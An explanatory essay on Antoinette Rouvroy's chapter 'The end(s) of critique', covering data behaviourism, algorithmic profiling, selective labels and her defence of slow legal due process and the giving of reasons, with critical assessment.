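# Antoinette Rouvroy's "The end(s) of critique: data behaviourism versus due process"

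## What is the chapter, and what does it set out to show?

*The end(s) of critique: data behaviourism versus due process* (2013) is a book chapter by the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy. It is about profiling, the practice of sorting people by patterns in data about many people to predict what each of them may do or want. Rouvroy argues that profiling gives organisations a kind of knowledge that nobody has to test, argue for or put to the person concerned, which leaves very little room for objecting to it. She contrasts profiling with the slow, wordy procedures of law, in which people give reasons and can dispute the rules themselves.

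Rouvroy received her doctorate in law from the European University Institute in Florence in 2006 and is a researcher at the University of Namur, funded by Belgium's national science fund. According to a CV published by the Council of Europe, she worked mainly on predictive genetics and its place in neoliberal government from 2000 to 2005, and turned to data mining after joining Namur's research centre on information, law and society in 2007. The two subjects are closely related, since genetic tests and data profiles both assign a probability to a person before anything has happened.

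Rouvroy's chapter appeared in Hildebrandt and de Vries's *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn* (2013), a collection on profiling by lawyers and philosophers of technology. Mireille Hildebrandt then held a chair in data protection and the rule of law at Radboud University Nijmegen, and Katja de Vries worked at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The editors and authors use "computational turn" to mean the spread of data mining and profiling through government and business. The book opens with an account of machine learning, followed by a part called "Anticipating machines" and a final part on resistance and solutions. Rouvroy's is chapter 6 (pages 143 to 167), the last before the final part.

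Rouvroy first presented the ideas at a seminar that Hildebrandt, de Vries and Solon Barocas held in Brussels on 26 January 2011, under what became the book's title. Her French companion article, *Pour une défense de l'éprouvante inopérationnalité du droit* (Rouvroy 2011), published that April, thanks the participants and announces a piece called "The end(s) of critique: due process vs. the computational turn". By the time Routledge published the chapter, "data behaviourism" had replaced "the computational turn" in the subtitle. The new term is narrower, because the computational turn covers every large database and every program that mines one, while data behaviourism is Rouvroy's own name for producing knowledge about future conduct from data alone, without regard to a person's motives, speech or account of themselves. She continued to lecture on the theme, and *Algorithmic governmentality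 and the end(s) of critique* (2013), the Institute of Network Cultures' report on a talk she gave in Amsterdam that November, used the phrase "knowledge without truth" to sum up the change she described.

### Profiling around 2011

Rouvroy defines data mining as the use of database technology and statistical modelling "to uncover hidden patterns and subtle relationships in data" and to infer rules for predicting future results. She takes this definition from a 2004 report by the US General Accounting Office, the federal government's auditor. The auditors listed federal agencies' aims for data mining, which included improving service, detecting fraud and waste, managing staff, and tracing criminals and terrorists. Many of the agencies' projects used personal information, some of it from private companies' databases.

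Profiling applies the results to people. For example, a bank may hold records of several million card payments, some of which turned out to be fraudulent. Software looks for features that the fraudulent payments share, such as an odd hour, a certain sequence of shops, or a sudden change of country. These features make up the profile. When a new payment fits it, the bank's system blocks the card. Nobody at the bank needs to know why those features go with fraud. Rouvroy is troubled that nobody needs to have formed any opinion of the cardholder either.

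Rouvroy names crime prevention, health management, marketing and entertainment as fields where profiling had become crucial. The applications she lists include individual recommendations, "intelligent" video surveillance and smart environments, which are rooms or streets with sensors that adjust to whoever is in them. She also mentions Farecast, a feature of Microsoft's Bing that examined 225 billion flight and price records to advise travellers when to buy a ticket. Farecast is a slightly odd example because it predicted prices rather than people, but it illustrates the appeal of such systems, since travellers saved money without having to think about why fares move.

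Some of this was everyday practice by 2011 and some was still a plan. In another chapter of the volume, *On decision transparency, or how to enhance data protection*, Bert-Jaap Koops (2013) treats the fully sensor-fitted environment as a vision that might or might not come true. The databases, however, already existed. Koops cites an estimate, commissioned by the Dutch data protection authority, that the average Dutch citizen appeared in 250 to 500 of them, and more socially active people in up to 1,000. He admits that even as a privacy scholar, he has no idea which data they hold about him.

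Looking inside would not necessarily have helped either. In *Privacy, due process and the computational turn*, De Vries gives two reasons why learning algorithms, the programs that build models from large datasets, are opaque. Companies treat them as business secrets, but more often the problem is that running them produces sequences of calculation too complex for people to grasp or represent.

### Due process, critique and government

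Due process is the legal term for the procedures that protect people subject to a decision. These typically include advance notice, access to the evidence, an impartial hearing, a statement of reasons and a way to appeal. Tenants facing eviction and civil servants facing dismissal rely on them.

In American constitutional law, due process binds the state but mostly not private companies, so it would be of little use against a bank or a search engine. The volume therefore uses the term more broadly. For Koops, it covers the chance to contest one's treatment by the state "or similarly powerful organisations". In her chapter, *Profile transparency by design*, Hildebrandt defines it as an effective capability to contest decisions that significantly affect one's life, and adds that people can contest only what they are aware of and can foresee. Rouvroy connects it with a more general idea she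 calls appearance, the moment when actual persons or things come before others for questioning, whether in a court or a laboratory.

Rouvroy also uses "critique" in a special sense, which she takes from a lecture the French philosopher Michel Foucault gave to the French Society of Philosophy on 27 May 1978. Critique in this sense means questioning the standard by which a case is judged, whereas in ordinary speech a critic applies the standard. In her paraphrase, it means "challenging the very categories" that shape in advance how someone sees and judges other people and their circumstances. Suppose a welfare office's software marks a claimant as a high fraud risk. If she replies that the office has mixed up two files and that she belongs in the low-risk group, she is disputing how it classified her. She is engaging in critique if she asks why the office should sort claimants by suspicion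 at all, or why moving house often should count as a sign of dishonesty.

Rouvroy's use of "government" also draws on Foucault, who used the word in an old, broad sense that covered the guidance of children, households and souls as well as the running of a state. She defines government as "the practice of framing the fields of actions of others" and says that public authorities have no monopoly on it. On this definition, internet providers, search engines, social networks, marketers, employers, insurers, parents and schoolteachers all govern, whatever their aims and whether or not they succeed.

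The definition lets Rouvroy treat a shop's recommendations and a police camera as instances of algorithmic governmentality, her term for steering people's conduct by adapting their surroundings to predictions about them, without addressing them. But the definition is broad, and by itself it doesn't account for how much more is at stake in a border alert than in a film suggestion.

Rouvroy hypothesizes that profiling is attractive as a way to govern because governing requires knowing what other people could do and what would deter or encourage them. That knowledge was easy to get in close-knit communities with shared, unspoken norms. It becomes scarce as such communities dissolve and as people, goods and information move about more, and profiling appears able to supply it. Legislators and officials who find the world too complicated to govern by law therefore have a reason to be interested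 in profiling.

### The question and three reasons for doubt

Rouvroy asks "whether it is still possible to practice critical thinking after a computational turn". She distrusts two promises that people make for profiling. The first is objectivity, which she doubts because the method has turned away from experiment and the search for causes. The second is that it will treat people more as individuals, with more regard for their merits, needs and preferences. She replies that profilers deal with a person's profile rather than the person, and that they neither engage anyone's ability to reflect nor take account of the groups and institutions to which people belong.

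Rouvroy says at the start that whether the predictions are valid, whether "it works or not", is "not really crucial" to her inquiry. She examines the effort of perceiving, interpreting and judging that people no longer make once they rely on such systems, and what is lost when they stop making it. The objection that profiles are often wrong therefore does not refute her argument. But the argument still depends on a factual claim, that officials stop interpreting because a system appears to do it for them, which researchers could test by observing officials at work.

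Three things, she thinks, make critique so difficult here:

- Reality and the world become indistinguishable. The distinction comes from the sociologist Luc Boltanski. "Reality" is what institutions have represented and made stable; "the world" is everything that happens, including what no one foresaw. Critics need the gap between them, because an event that does not fit the official picture gives them something to hold against it.
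- Tests and trials become obsolete. Scientists, courts and people in their private lives all have ways of putting a claim to the proof. Software that produces predictions in real time, and triggers a response before the predicted act, leaves no occasion for them.
- Nobody addresses a human subject. Profilers work with fragments smaller than a person, such as a click or a payment, and with patterns larger than one, such as a type of customer. At no moment do they call on anyone to account for themselves. Rouvroy holds that people become subjects partly through being called on in this way, a process she calls subjectivation, and that without it there is no one to be recalcitrant.

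Rouvroy gave two reasons in the French article, the lapse of testing and the missing subject. She also discussed the collapse of the gap between reality and the world there, but as the setting of the problem. In the chapter she makes it a separate reason, so the argument is bolder and probably harder to check. One can find out whether a claimant got a hearing, but it is much less clear what one would have to observe to conclude that reality and the world had become indistinguishable.

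Rouvroy does not explain the brackets in "end(s)", but they most likely play on two senses of the word, termination and purpose. She raises the fear of termination in her conclusion, where she writes that a government which never confronts people "eradicates the conditions of critique". Her defence of law points to purpose, and she values law's delays and inefficiencies because they give people a time and a place to contest norms. On this reading, the title asks both whether critique is over and what it is for, which suggests that Rouvroy is not convinced it is over.

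### The remedies she does not share

The last part of the book is more practical. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum recommend obfuscation. A related paper of theirs, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, describes this as producing misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse an adversary or to increase the effort of separating bad data from good. They assume that refusing to give data is impractical, because so many essential transactions require it. *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, a later and more popular piece by the pair, mentions TrackMeNot, a browser plug-in that hides a user's real searches among fake ones.

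Koops sees a place for obfuscation, though perhaps as a last resort, and mainly favours decision transparency. He wants organisations to let people see, after a decision, which data went into it and how. He points to Amazon, which showed customers the past purchases behind its book recommendations and let them remove any that had been gifts. Hildebrandt also asks for transparency, but of the profiles and the digital infrastructure that carries them.

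Rouvroy rejects the general approach, though without naming her fellow contributors. She writes that technologies that enhance privacy or transparency are "disabled" because they operate within algorithmic governmentality. Amazon's page is a fair illustration, although she does not use it. A customer who strikes out a gift makes her profile more accurate, and Amazon continues to profile her. In Rouvroy's view, even if everything became transparent to everybody, there would be "just no space nor time for contesting".

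Rouvroy is closer to Koops than to Brunton and Nissenbaum. Koops also wants people to be able to challenge decisions, and doubts that information does much good unless somebody can use it. But Koops thinks people cannot contest a decision because they cannot see how an organisation reached it, while Rouvroy thinks that seeing this would change little as long as nobody has to appear before anyone else and give an account.

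## What is data behaviourism, and why would it escape testing?

Rouvroy's doubts about transparency come from her view of what a profile is. People who manage to read their own profiles find correlations that nobody has put forward as reasons for anything, whereas a court judgment gives reasons that its readers can dispute.

Rouvroy uses "data behaviourism" to mean knowledge that leaves out people's motives and their own accounts. The name recalls behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied observable conduct and treated conscious thought as a black box. She does not develop the comparison, but Sætra (2018), in *Science as a Vocation in the Era of Big Data*, does so for big data in general. He adds a parallel from economics, the theory of revealed preferences, in which economists infer what people want from what they buy instead of asking them. On Rouvroy's account, however, data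 miners have given up even the experiments that behaviourist psychologists ran.

### From raw data to profile

A footprint in the sand is a trace because a foot pressed it there. Someone can measure the footprint and turn it into data, but the data bear no imprint of the foot. Rouvroy expects the objection that people leave traces online, and replies that a person's clicks stop being traces once a company strips them of name and context and pools them with everyone else's. They then work as signals, a term she takes from the semiotician Umberto Eco. In his sense, one can calculate with a signal while ignoring its meaning, whereas a sign needs somebody to interpret it.

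To a caseworker, a benefit claimant's change of address may be a sign of a separation, a lost tenancy or a new job, and she has to ask the claimant to find out which. In a fraud model, the change is one value that counts towards the claimant's total score. If that score crosses a threshold, the software issues an alert, and nobody needs to know why the claimant moved.

The software looks for correlations among records from unrelated settings and, as with the blocked bank card, nobody has to know what causes them. Rouvroy writes that the "rate" of causes and intentions has dropped, meaning that people are less able or willing to use these ideas when they predict, regulate and explain. She takes the phrase from Walter Benjamin, who wrote in 1933 that the rate of experience had fallen, since soldiers had come back from the First World War mute, with nothing they could pass on. The comparison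 makes clear that her claim is about the habits of people who govern, not about whether causes and intentions still exist.

Finally, profiles seem like discoveries because they appear, "to the general public at least", to emerge from the databases by themselves. Rouvroy quotes a 2010 special report in *The Economist* that used "data" and "information" interchangeably, on the ground that the two were increasingly hard to tell apart. If knowledge is already in the data, then nobody made it and there is no author to question. She also calls this knowledge "atopic", or without a place, because it draws on records from many times and settings and so seems to come from no one's point of view. In a note she makes the large concession that people design, train and supervise the algorithms, though she thinks their role has become blurred as the programs have grown more autonomous.

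Sætra challenges the same appearance. The writer Chris Anderson declared that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves", and Sætra answers that data are theory-laden, because somebody's prior ideas and interests shaped what to observe and count. Rouvroy could agree with this, but she worries that people act as though Anderson were right.

### Reality and the world

This would matter for critique because of a distinction Boltanski draws between reality, the stable picture that institutions have built, and the world, which is whatever happens. He compares reality to risk and the world to uncertainty. A risk is a danger to which someone can attach a probability, as an insurer does with house fires. Boltanski counts risk among the tools for constructing reality that date from the eighteenth century. Some radical uncertainty always remains, and critique starts from it.

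Suppose a benefits office recognises two kinds of household, couples and people living alone. A woman who spends four nights a week nursing her former husband fits neither. The office may well decide her case badly, but once she has told her story at a hearing, the two categories look like a poor choice that somebody made. A profiling system has no categories as rigid as these. It records her nights away as phone locations and a drop in electricity use, then adjusts its patterns to fit them, so nothing she does contradicts it.

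Rouvroy concludes that data behaviourism creates the widest possible zone in which reality and the world are indistinct. People take the databases for the world, and then look for reality inside them. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the databases leave out a great deal, including the woman's reasons. Rouvroy half admits this when she writes elsewhere of a "quasi-indistinction" that arises *de facto*, partly because officials and companies increasingly base decisions on profiles. The claim is more plausible as one about practice, because if an office acts only on its database, anything missing from the database has no effect on what the office does.

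*The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, an article on algorithms in legal practice, uses Boltanski to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. It treats the picture that profilers produce as another staged reality, and a fragile one. Once somebody points out its contradictions, it looks arbitrary, and people find it hard to defer to it blindly again. Boltanski's distinction is compatible with either view. The disagreement is about whether anyone will be able to notice the contradictions, which depends on tests.

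### What is new compared with older statistics

Governments were counting and sorting people long before data mining, so Rouvroy needs to show that something has changed. She begins with benchmarking, the practice of comparing people or organisations by a common measure. She takes from the historian of statistics Alain Desrosières the point that such a measure is a convention. For example, people have to agree on when a wait begins before they can compare waiting times at two hospitals, and the managers of the hospital that does worse can dispute the definition. Benchmarking forces everybody to argue in the language of numbers, but they can still argue, so Rouvroy finds it compatible with due process. However, she says that the value of a measure is only "ideally" negotiated.

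In Rouvroy's account, epidemiologists use statistics to test hypotheses. They may suspect that a chemical causes a cancer and collect data that could prove them wrong. Data miners, she argues, neither start from a hypothesis about the world nor confirm or refute one. She cites a 2010 policy brief by González Fuster, Gutwirth and Ellyne, who wrote that profilers start without a question and that the correlations they find prompt the questions afterwards.

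Rouvroy also rejects the idea that profiling revives nineteenth-century determinism, although the slogan that anything is predictable sounds similar. Pierre-Simon Laplace held in 1814 that even seemingly free acts obey laws as necessary as those of physics, and in 1835 Adolphe Quetelet constructed "the average man". In Rouvroy's view, profiling appeals to people precisely because they no longer find such laws plausible, and because human beings seem too varied and mobile to understand in that way. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, likewise describe big data as a move away from the average man, towards capturing social reality without reference to any average or norm.

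Rouvroy explained the statistical side of this in an October 2014 debate with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, published in English as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016). Earlier statisticians ignored points far from the average as noise. Data miners can use those points to profile even the most unusual person. Someone judged against Quetelet's "average man" could at least object that they were not average. They can't make that objection if the profile already includes their oddities, and refusing to be profiled begins to look like refusing to be themselves.

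### Why tests fall away

Rouvroy often uses the French word *épreuve*, which can mean a test, a trial or an ordeal. Witnesses, experts and people who confess all give evidence in words, which is slow because somebody has to find them, listen to them and decide whether to believe them. A profile is available at once and looks impartial. Rouvroy says that profiles make spoken evidence seem obsolete rather than proving witnesses wrong, so the two never really compete.

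A profiling system also never seems to face a test it could fail. Rouvroy calls this "backward performativity". Every recorded event, whether or not it fits an existing profile, helps to refine the system and in that sense "validates" it. She puts the word in quotation marks because true validation requires a point outside the system. She draws the odd but interesting conclusion that this knowledge has force in proportion to its "non-robustness". Profiles gain authority from being hard to challenge, rather than from surviving challenges as scientific claims normally do.

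Rouvroy somewhat blurs the difference between correcting a model and confirming it. If a shop's software predicts that a customer will buy a tent and she buys a piano, the engineers count an error, even if the purchase improves the next prediction. Rouvroy's point is stronger when applied to profiling as a whole, since no single error gives anyone a reason to abandon it. But the same is true of weather forecasting, which people test all the time.

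Rouvroy's argument is stronger when an organisation acts before the predicted event. In an invented example, an office pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 1% will make a fraudulent claim in the coming year. Its model correctly flags 80% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit fraud | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
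| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags, about 14%, are right. Honest claimants outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces most of the flags. The model classifies almost 95% of all claimants correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of them.

If the office keeps paying everyone and investigates at the end of the year, it can fill in this table. If it instead stops the 5,750 payments in advance, nobody flagged can commit the predicted fraud, so the 800 people who would have committed it and the 4,950 who would not have leave identical records. The office can still find the 200 cases it missed, but in the "flagged" column it knows only the total. Rouvroy writes in a note that the proportion of false positives "will be impossible to assess". The problem gets worse if staff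 record every stopped payment as a fraud prevented. The model will then appear to have been right all 5,750 times, and the engineers will train the next version on those records.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone sees. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give the example of bail. A defendant in jail cannot fail to appear for trial, so nobody learns whether she would have done so if released. Similarly, banks never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute coronary syndrome, describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers lack outcomes for patients whom doctors did not test.

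"Impossible" is too strong, though. The office could pick 500 flagged claimants at random and keep paying them. About 70 would turn out to be fraudulent, which would give the office the 14% figure. If the model looked for past fraud, investigators could also check the flagged files for evidence. These checks cost money, and the random trial lets some fraud happen, so they will be done only if somebody wants the answer. The problem is also older than profiling, since a judge who jails a defendant on a hunch also prevents anyone from finding out what the defendant would have done. Rouvroy's note identifies a drawback of acting in advance, which software allows an office to do to thousands of people at once.

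### Can she set accuracy aside?

Rouvroy has a good reason for not asking whether the predictions are valid. An objection based on errors would no longer apply once engineers fixed them, and she wants one that would hold even against a perfect system. If the office's model flagged exactly the 1,000 future fraudsters and nobody else, she could still object that the office had stopped their payments without giving them a hearing, and before they had done anything.

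But she also argues that critique has become very difficult. A lot of critique begins with error, and *The Ghost in the Legal Machine* disagrees with her on this point, calling it crucial to make inaccuracies clear as a basis for critique. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) find recurring flaws in systems that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, and argue that these flaws cancel the claimed benefits. They therefore consider any such system illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids these flaws.

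Asking about accuracy can also lead people to question the categories being used. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used program that selected patients for extra care, using the cost of their care as a stand-in for need. Judged by cost, it seemed to work equally well across racial groups, but researchers found large racial disparities when they compared its scores with more direct measures of health. Black patients had typically incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to getting care. The researchers had set out to check a prediction, but the test led them to dispute what the program's developers meant by "need", which is critique in Foucault's sense.

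The case also counts against the idea that profilers have no hypotheses, since somebody had assumed that cost reflects need. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target variable, the outcome a model predicts. One wanted to predict students' "academic work ethic" and defined it as the gap between their actual grades and the grades their test scores would suggest. Another first tried to predict heart problems in people with diabetes, found this hard, and switched to kidney function. The people who make such choices can be asked to defend them.

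Developers also test their models, usually by holding back some of their records, training the model on the rest and comparing its predictions with the held-back records. Rouvroy accepts that people check and monitor these systems, but argues that they check only "operationality", or whether a system does what its owners want. The held-back records come from the same database and carry the same labels, so they do not provide the outside point she requires. The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues partly support her. Several data scientists had strict cutoffs for predictive performance but were much more flexible about validity, or whether the model measured what they meant it to measure.

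Still, outside points exist, and people use them. One interviewee built a model that predicted coeliac test results quite accurately, but dropped the project after realising that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic meant to use the model on everybody. Liu and colleagues also report on the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. In an external evaluation, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial of data-driven student advising showed a seven-percentage-point rise in graduation rates.

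So data mining does not in itself prevent testing. Rouvroy's argument fits best where nobody outside the organisation has the access, money or motive to run a test. Her chapter contains no evidence on how common that is.

### The debate with Stiegler

By her 2014 debate with Stiegler, Rouvroy had shifted her position somewhat. There she separates what data miners do from what she calls "Big Data ideology". According to the ideology, raw data emanate from nature. In practice, she says, producing them takes sophisticated work, and she describes cleaning the data as a purification that removes their context and their link to individual lives. The chapter had mostly presented this loss of context as a feature of the data, whereas in the debate she presents it as something people do to them.

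This makes her theory easier to defend. Evidence that data scientists construct their targets no longer counts against it, because she is attacking the belief that nobody constructs anything. The theory is also more modest, since people can give up a belief.

The chapter calls data behaviourism a new "truth regime", after Foucault's term for the processes by which a society establishes what it will take as true. In 2014 Rouvroy revised this claim, speaking more of a crisis of such regimes than of the arrival of a new one. Foucault's regimes depended on institutions, and on people who committed themselves by testifying or confessing. Algorithms produce hypotheses that "will not necessarily be verified but they will be operational", and nobody has to vouch for them.

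Rouvroy then named three things that she thought escape digitisation: the plans and utopias that people never carried out, the future that they have yet to realise, and matters such as misery and pity, which she thought distinguished a human judge from a robot. Stiegler objected that everything can be digitised, and that the question is what can be reduced to calculation. He relied on Kant's distinction between the understanding, which analyses and could in principle be automated, and reason, which decides. He thought that Anderson had treated the understanding as sufficient when he announced the end of theory. Stiegler wanted people to be able to interrupt automation and interpret the results, though he did not want to halt it.

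Rouvroy accepted the distinction and did not insist that anything is permanently beyond digitisation. She turned instead to the body, saying that birth, death, illness and suffering still happen to people in ways that are hard to predict or digitise, and that they make empathy possible. She regarded this as complementary to Stiegler's view. She also gave up on the search for a single truth. She said that law, statistics and physics each have their own way of establishing what is real, and that the disagreements between them are worth keeping.

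Stiegler's version of the question seems better. A hospital can record pain on a scale from one to ten, so suffering can be entered in a database, but the score does not determine what anybody owes the patient. Similarly, the invented benefits office could run its random check and learn that about six in seven of its flags are wrong. It would still have to decide whether preventing 800 frauds justifies cutting off 4,950 honest people, however much more data it collected about the claimants.

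## Why does she defend slow legal procedure and the giving of reasons?

If data cannot settle whether the benefits office should stop the flagged payments, somebody has to decide, and Rouvroy wants the people affected to have a say. Courts and legislatures can give them one, though slowly and at some expense. She defends what "usually appear as the weaknesses" of law, including its delays, inefficiency and patchy enforcement. She begins with how lawmakers get people to comply.

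### Law leaves people able to disobey

Rouvroy takes her account of legal commands from the English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who split each command into two laws. Legislators use a direction-giving law to tell people what to do, such as to declare their income when they claim a benefit. They use an inducement-giving law to supply a motive to comply. If the motive is punishment, they address this second law to a judge, who is to punish anyone who disobeys.

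The claimant is therefore told to declare the income and threatened with a penalty if she doesn't, but she can still leave it off the form. She may weigh the penalty against the gain, or comply out of habit or respect for authority, as Rouvroy acknowledges in a note. If she declares her income this year, she can still hide it next year. Rouvroy follows the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who holds that such a capacity exists whether or not anyone uses it, and she suspects that having unused capacities is a large part of what makes someone a subject.

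Pre-emption takes away people's capacity to disobey a rule. Suppose a city wants drivers to stay under 50 km/h. It can ban speeding and fine drivers who break the ban. It can look for the causes, perhaps find that delivery firms set impossible schedules, and make the firms change them. Or it can require cars that cannot go faster than 50 within the city limits. Only the last is pre-emption, and it works without anyone knowing why people speed. In her 2014 debate with Stiegler, Rouvroy conceded that the distinction between prevention and pre-emption might seem futile, but she insisted on it because of how pre-emption affects the norm.

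A driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital can break an ordinary speed limit. If the police fine her, she can contest the fine, and a court then has to decide whether the limit applies in an emergency. If a device in her car prevents her from speeding, she arrives late and there is no offence for a court to consider. Rouvroy argued that when nobody can break a norm, no court has to interpret it, and so nobody can contest it there. This goes a little too far, since the driver could sue over the device itself. But she would have to challenge the whole scheme, which is much harder than defending a single decision to speed.

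Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, a lecture in political philosophy, describes how Meta gave each avatar in its Horizon virtual world a boundary that others cannot cross, instead of telling users not to grope each other's avatars. Few people will miss the lost option, so pre-emption is not always regrettable. Lazar then imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where designers have removed every forbidden option. Its residents have no duty to obey, because such a duty "presupposes one has the option to disobey". He argues that they could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose for them, but Rouvroy's worry is that they would have nowhere to ask it.

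Rouvroy also describes a milder technique, in which organisations send people alerts that trigger a reflex. For example, a shopper's phone buzzes with an offer as she passes the shop. She looks at it before deciding whether she wants to, although nobody has threatened her or given her a reason to look.

### Governing without addressing anyone

Rouvroy writes that the only "subject" algorithmic governmentality needs is a "statistical body", the constantly changing mass of everybody's records. A tax inspector who suspects a shopkeeper has to write to him, and he can reply, whereas a profiler needs only his late payment and postcode and never has to ask him about either.

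She contrasts this with neoliberal government, which in her view demands that people endlessly manage, evaluate and improve themselves. She does not like these demands, but employees filling in a self-appraisal do at least have to think about what they are doing and why.

Rouvroy concludes that algorithmic governmentality may chill behaviour less than visible surveillance does, which she says goes against part of the surveillance studies community. People who walk past a camera know roughly what the guards are looking for and adjust their conduct, sometimes giving up lawful activities. They cannot adjust in this way if they don't know which combination of purchases and journeys counts against them.

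Warnsholdt (2021), in *Wie ist Geschichte a priori möglich?*, compares Rouvroy with Shoshana Zuboff, the theorist of "surveillance capitalism". Zuboff expects "anticipatory conformity", in which people conform in advance because they see no way out, whereas Rouvroy expects no such chilling effect. Rouvroy's claim seems right only as long as people don't know what affects their scores. If claimants learned that moving house raises their fraud scores, some would presumably hesitate to move. How often people find out is an empirical question that Rouvroy leaves open. On her account, the absence of a chilling effect is little comfort, because people who feel watched at least know that there is a norm they could object to.

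### What happens at a hearing

Suppose the benefits office accuses a claimant of fraud and she gets a hearing some months later. The office has to say which rule she broke, so she can dispute both the facts and the rule itself. In the meantime, she can look for documents and witnesses, and other people can notice the rule and campaign against it. This is roughly what Rouvroy means when she says that law organises the challenge to its own norms through trials and legislation. Even weak enforcement is useful, because without breaches there would be few cases in which to challenge a rule.

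The claimant also has to talk about her actions after the fact, which Rouvroy calls authorship. Rouvroy's explanation draws on the French word *motif*, which means both a reason for acting and a pattern in a design. The claimant may not have had one clear reason for moving house four times. At the hearing she connects a rent rise, a violent partner and a cousin's spare room, and her account gives the moves a pattern that nobody could have found in the address records.

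Rouvroy takes from the American philosopher Judith Butler the idea that people become subjects by giving an account of themselves, whether or not the account is true. This applies even in court, which is supposed to establish the truth. A claimant who lies at her hearing may lose her case because of it, but she has still put herself forward as the person who answers for those four moves, and others can question her and hold her to her story.

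In the debate with Stiegler, Rouvroy illustrated the point with the French philosopher Louis Althusser, who killed his wife in 1980 and never stood trial because psychiatrists judged that he had not been responsible for his actions. Rouvroy reads his autobiography as a melancholy reflection on the missing trial, which might have let him recognise himself in what he had done. The example is uncomfortable, since the decision spared him a possible prison sentence, but it is useful because nobody doubted that he had killed her. He lacked an occasion to answer for the killing, which better information would not have given him.

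She also said that a confession in court counts as true because the law gives it that value, whether or not it matches past events. In her words, "the real of the law is not the real of the act". This is overstated, as judges do reject confessions that do not fit the evidence. Still, identifiable people make legal findings by a known procedure, so others know whom to challenge and how. Rouvroy thought that lawyers were putting this at risk by relying on facts from economists and other experts in order to seem more effective and legitimate. She urged them to take law seriously and accept its "ungracefulness".

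Rouvroy therefore suggests that due process, subjectivation and critique "may well be three different names" for one demand. At the hearing, which is due process, the claimant is called on to speak for herself, which is subjectivation. She can then ask why the office treats frequent moves as suspicious, which is critique. In practice, the three don't always occur together. Many people use a hearing only to say that the office has mixed up two files, and journalists criticise welfare rules without any hearing. It seems safer to say that a hearing gives people an opportunity for subjectivation and critique.

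### "The common", and why theatre belongs with the court

Rouvroy wants to protect what she calls "the common", the space between people in which they appear before one another and speak to one another. It is not a possession or a shared identity, and it exists only while people are addressing each other. She starts from the common rather than from personal data rights because those rights treat each person as the owner of a private stock of information, and owning information does not make others listen to its owner.

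In 2014 Rouvroy located the common in disagreement. People who already agree on the vocabulary and the facts have little need to meet. She also thought people could hardly bear the common without empathy.

Rouvroy lists courts alongside theatre, literature and the laboratory as places where this can happen. She says little about each, but it is fairly clear that in all of them people interrupt the ordinary flow of events and use their own rules to establish what is real. A theatre audience can watch a murder and think about the murderer without having to do anything about him. A novelist can give reasons to someone whom a police file describes only as a thief. Chemists study a compound under conditions that may prove them wrong, which is the kind of test she thinks profilers avoid. Rouvroy wants several such places so that no single version of reality goes unopposed.

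Rouvroy thinks slow legal procedure and the giving of reasons are in danger because of a style of government intent on removing friction from life. She doesn't blame technology as such, and sees the success of profiling as a symptom of this style of government. In 2014 she also blamed laziness.

### Objections

Rouvroy calls the autonomous legal subject a functional fiction. Judges have to presuppose such a person, much as they presuppose that a company can make a promise, but they can do so without believing that she exists. Rouvroy also writes that with regard to the subject "there has never been anything to be nostalgic about". She thus anticipates part of an objection to her defence of procedure, which is that talk of authors and reasons can look like a return to the liberal individual, who knows her own mind, chooses freely and needs only to be left alone. Legal systems that celebrated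 this individual also treated enslaved people as property.

Her appeal to authorship still holds, because on Butler's view authorship is something people do at the hearing rather than an ability they bring to it. But this account of authorship fits less well with the first half of her argument. Bentham's claimant weighs gains and penalties long before any hearing, and pre-emption can only take away an ability someone already has. Rouvroy could answer that bodies have abilities before anyone becomes a subject, and her references to Spinoza suggest this answer. But then pre-emption removes an option, as a locked door does, and she would need to explain why the loss is worse when pre-emption causes it.

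The idea of a fiction also doesn't help people who would rather not be asked to account for themselves at all. A migrant without papers, for example, may be safer if no official ever asks her to. Rouvroy acknowledged in the debate that giving an account can be a burden. She noted that the institutions Foucault described had forced people to confess and testify, and that people had perhaps never felt as free as under algorithmic governmentality. She still prefers the hearing, but doesn't really explain what she would say to the migrant.

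Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar whom Rouvroy quotes in a note, raises a different challenge. He wrote in 2011 that if the legislature accepts data mining, it "might only require limited judicial review", while officers' discretion calls for greater scrutiny. His argument has some force, because a customs officer may search people out of prejudice and nobody can inspect a hunch, whereas an auditor could run a program on thousands of old cases and see whom it picks out. Rouvroy cites him as an example of the faith that number-crunching overcomes human bias and does not answer him directly, but her wider argument suggests a reply. Legislators who approve data mining have not approved the patterns it finds, which did not exist when they voted and may have changed a month later. A judge can also ask the officer why he searched a particular woman, and he has to give some answer. Zarsky's comparison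 is a good reason to distrust hunches, but it does not show that people flagged by software need less of a hearing.

Perhaps the most damaging objection is that much profiling doesn't stop anybody from doing anything. If the invented benefits office kept paying the 5,750 flagged claimants and sent inspectors to them, they could all still commit fraud, and each would meet a person who asks questions. Lazar points out that old code and security holes make pre-emption imperfect even online, where designers have the most control. His account of algorithmic power also leaves out the risk scores that judges consult on bail, since a person still makes the decision.

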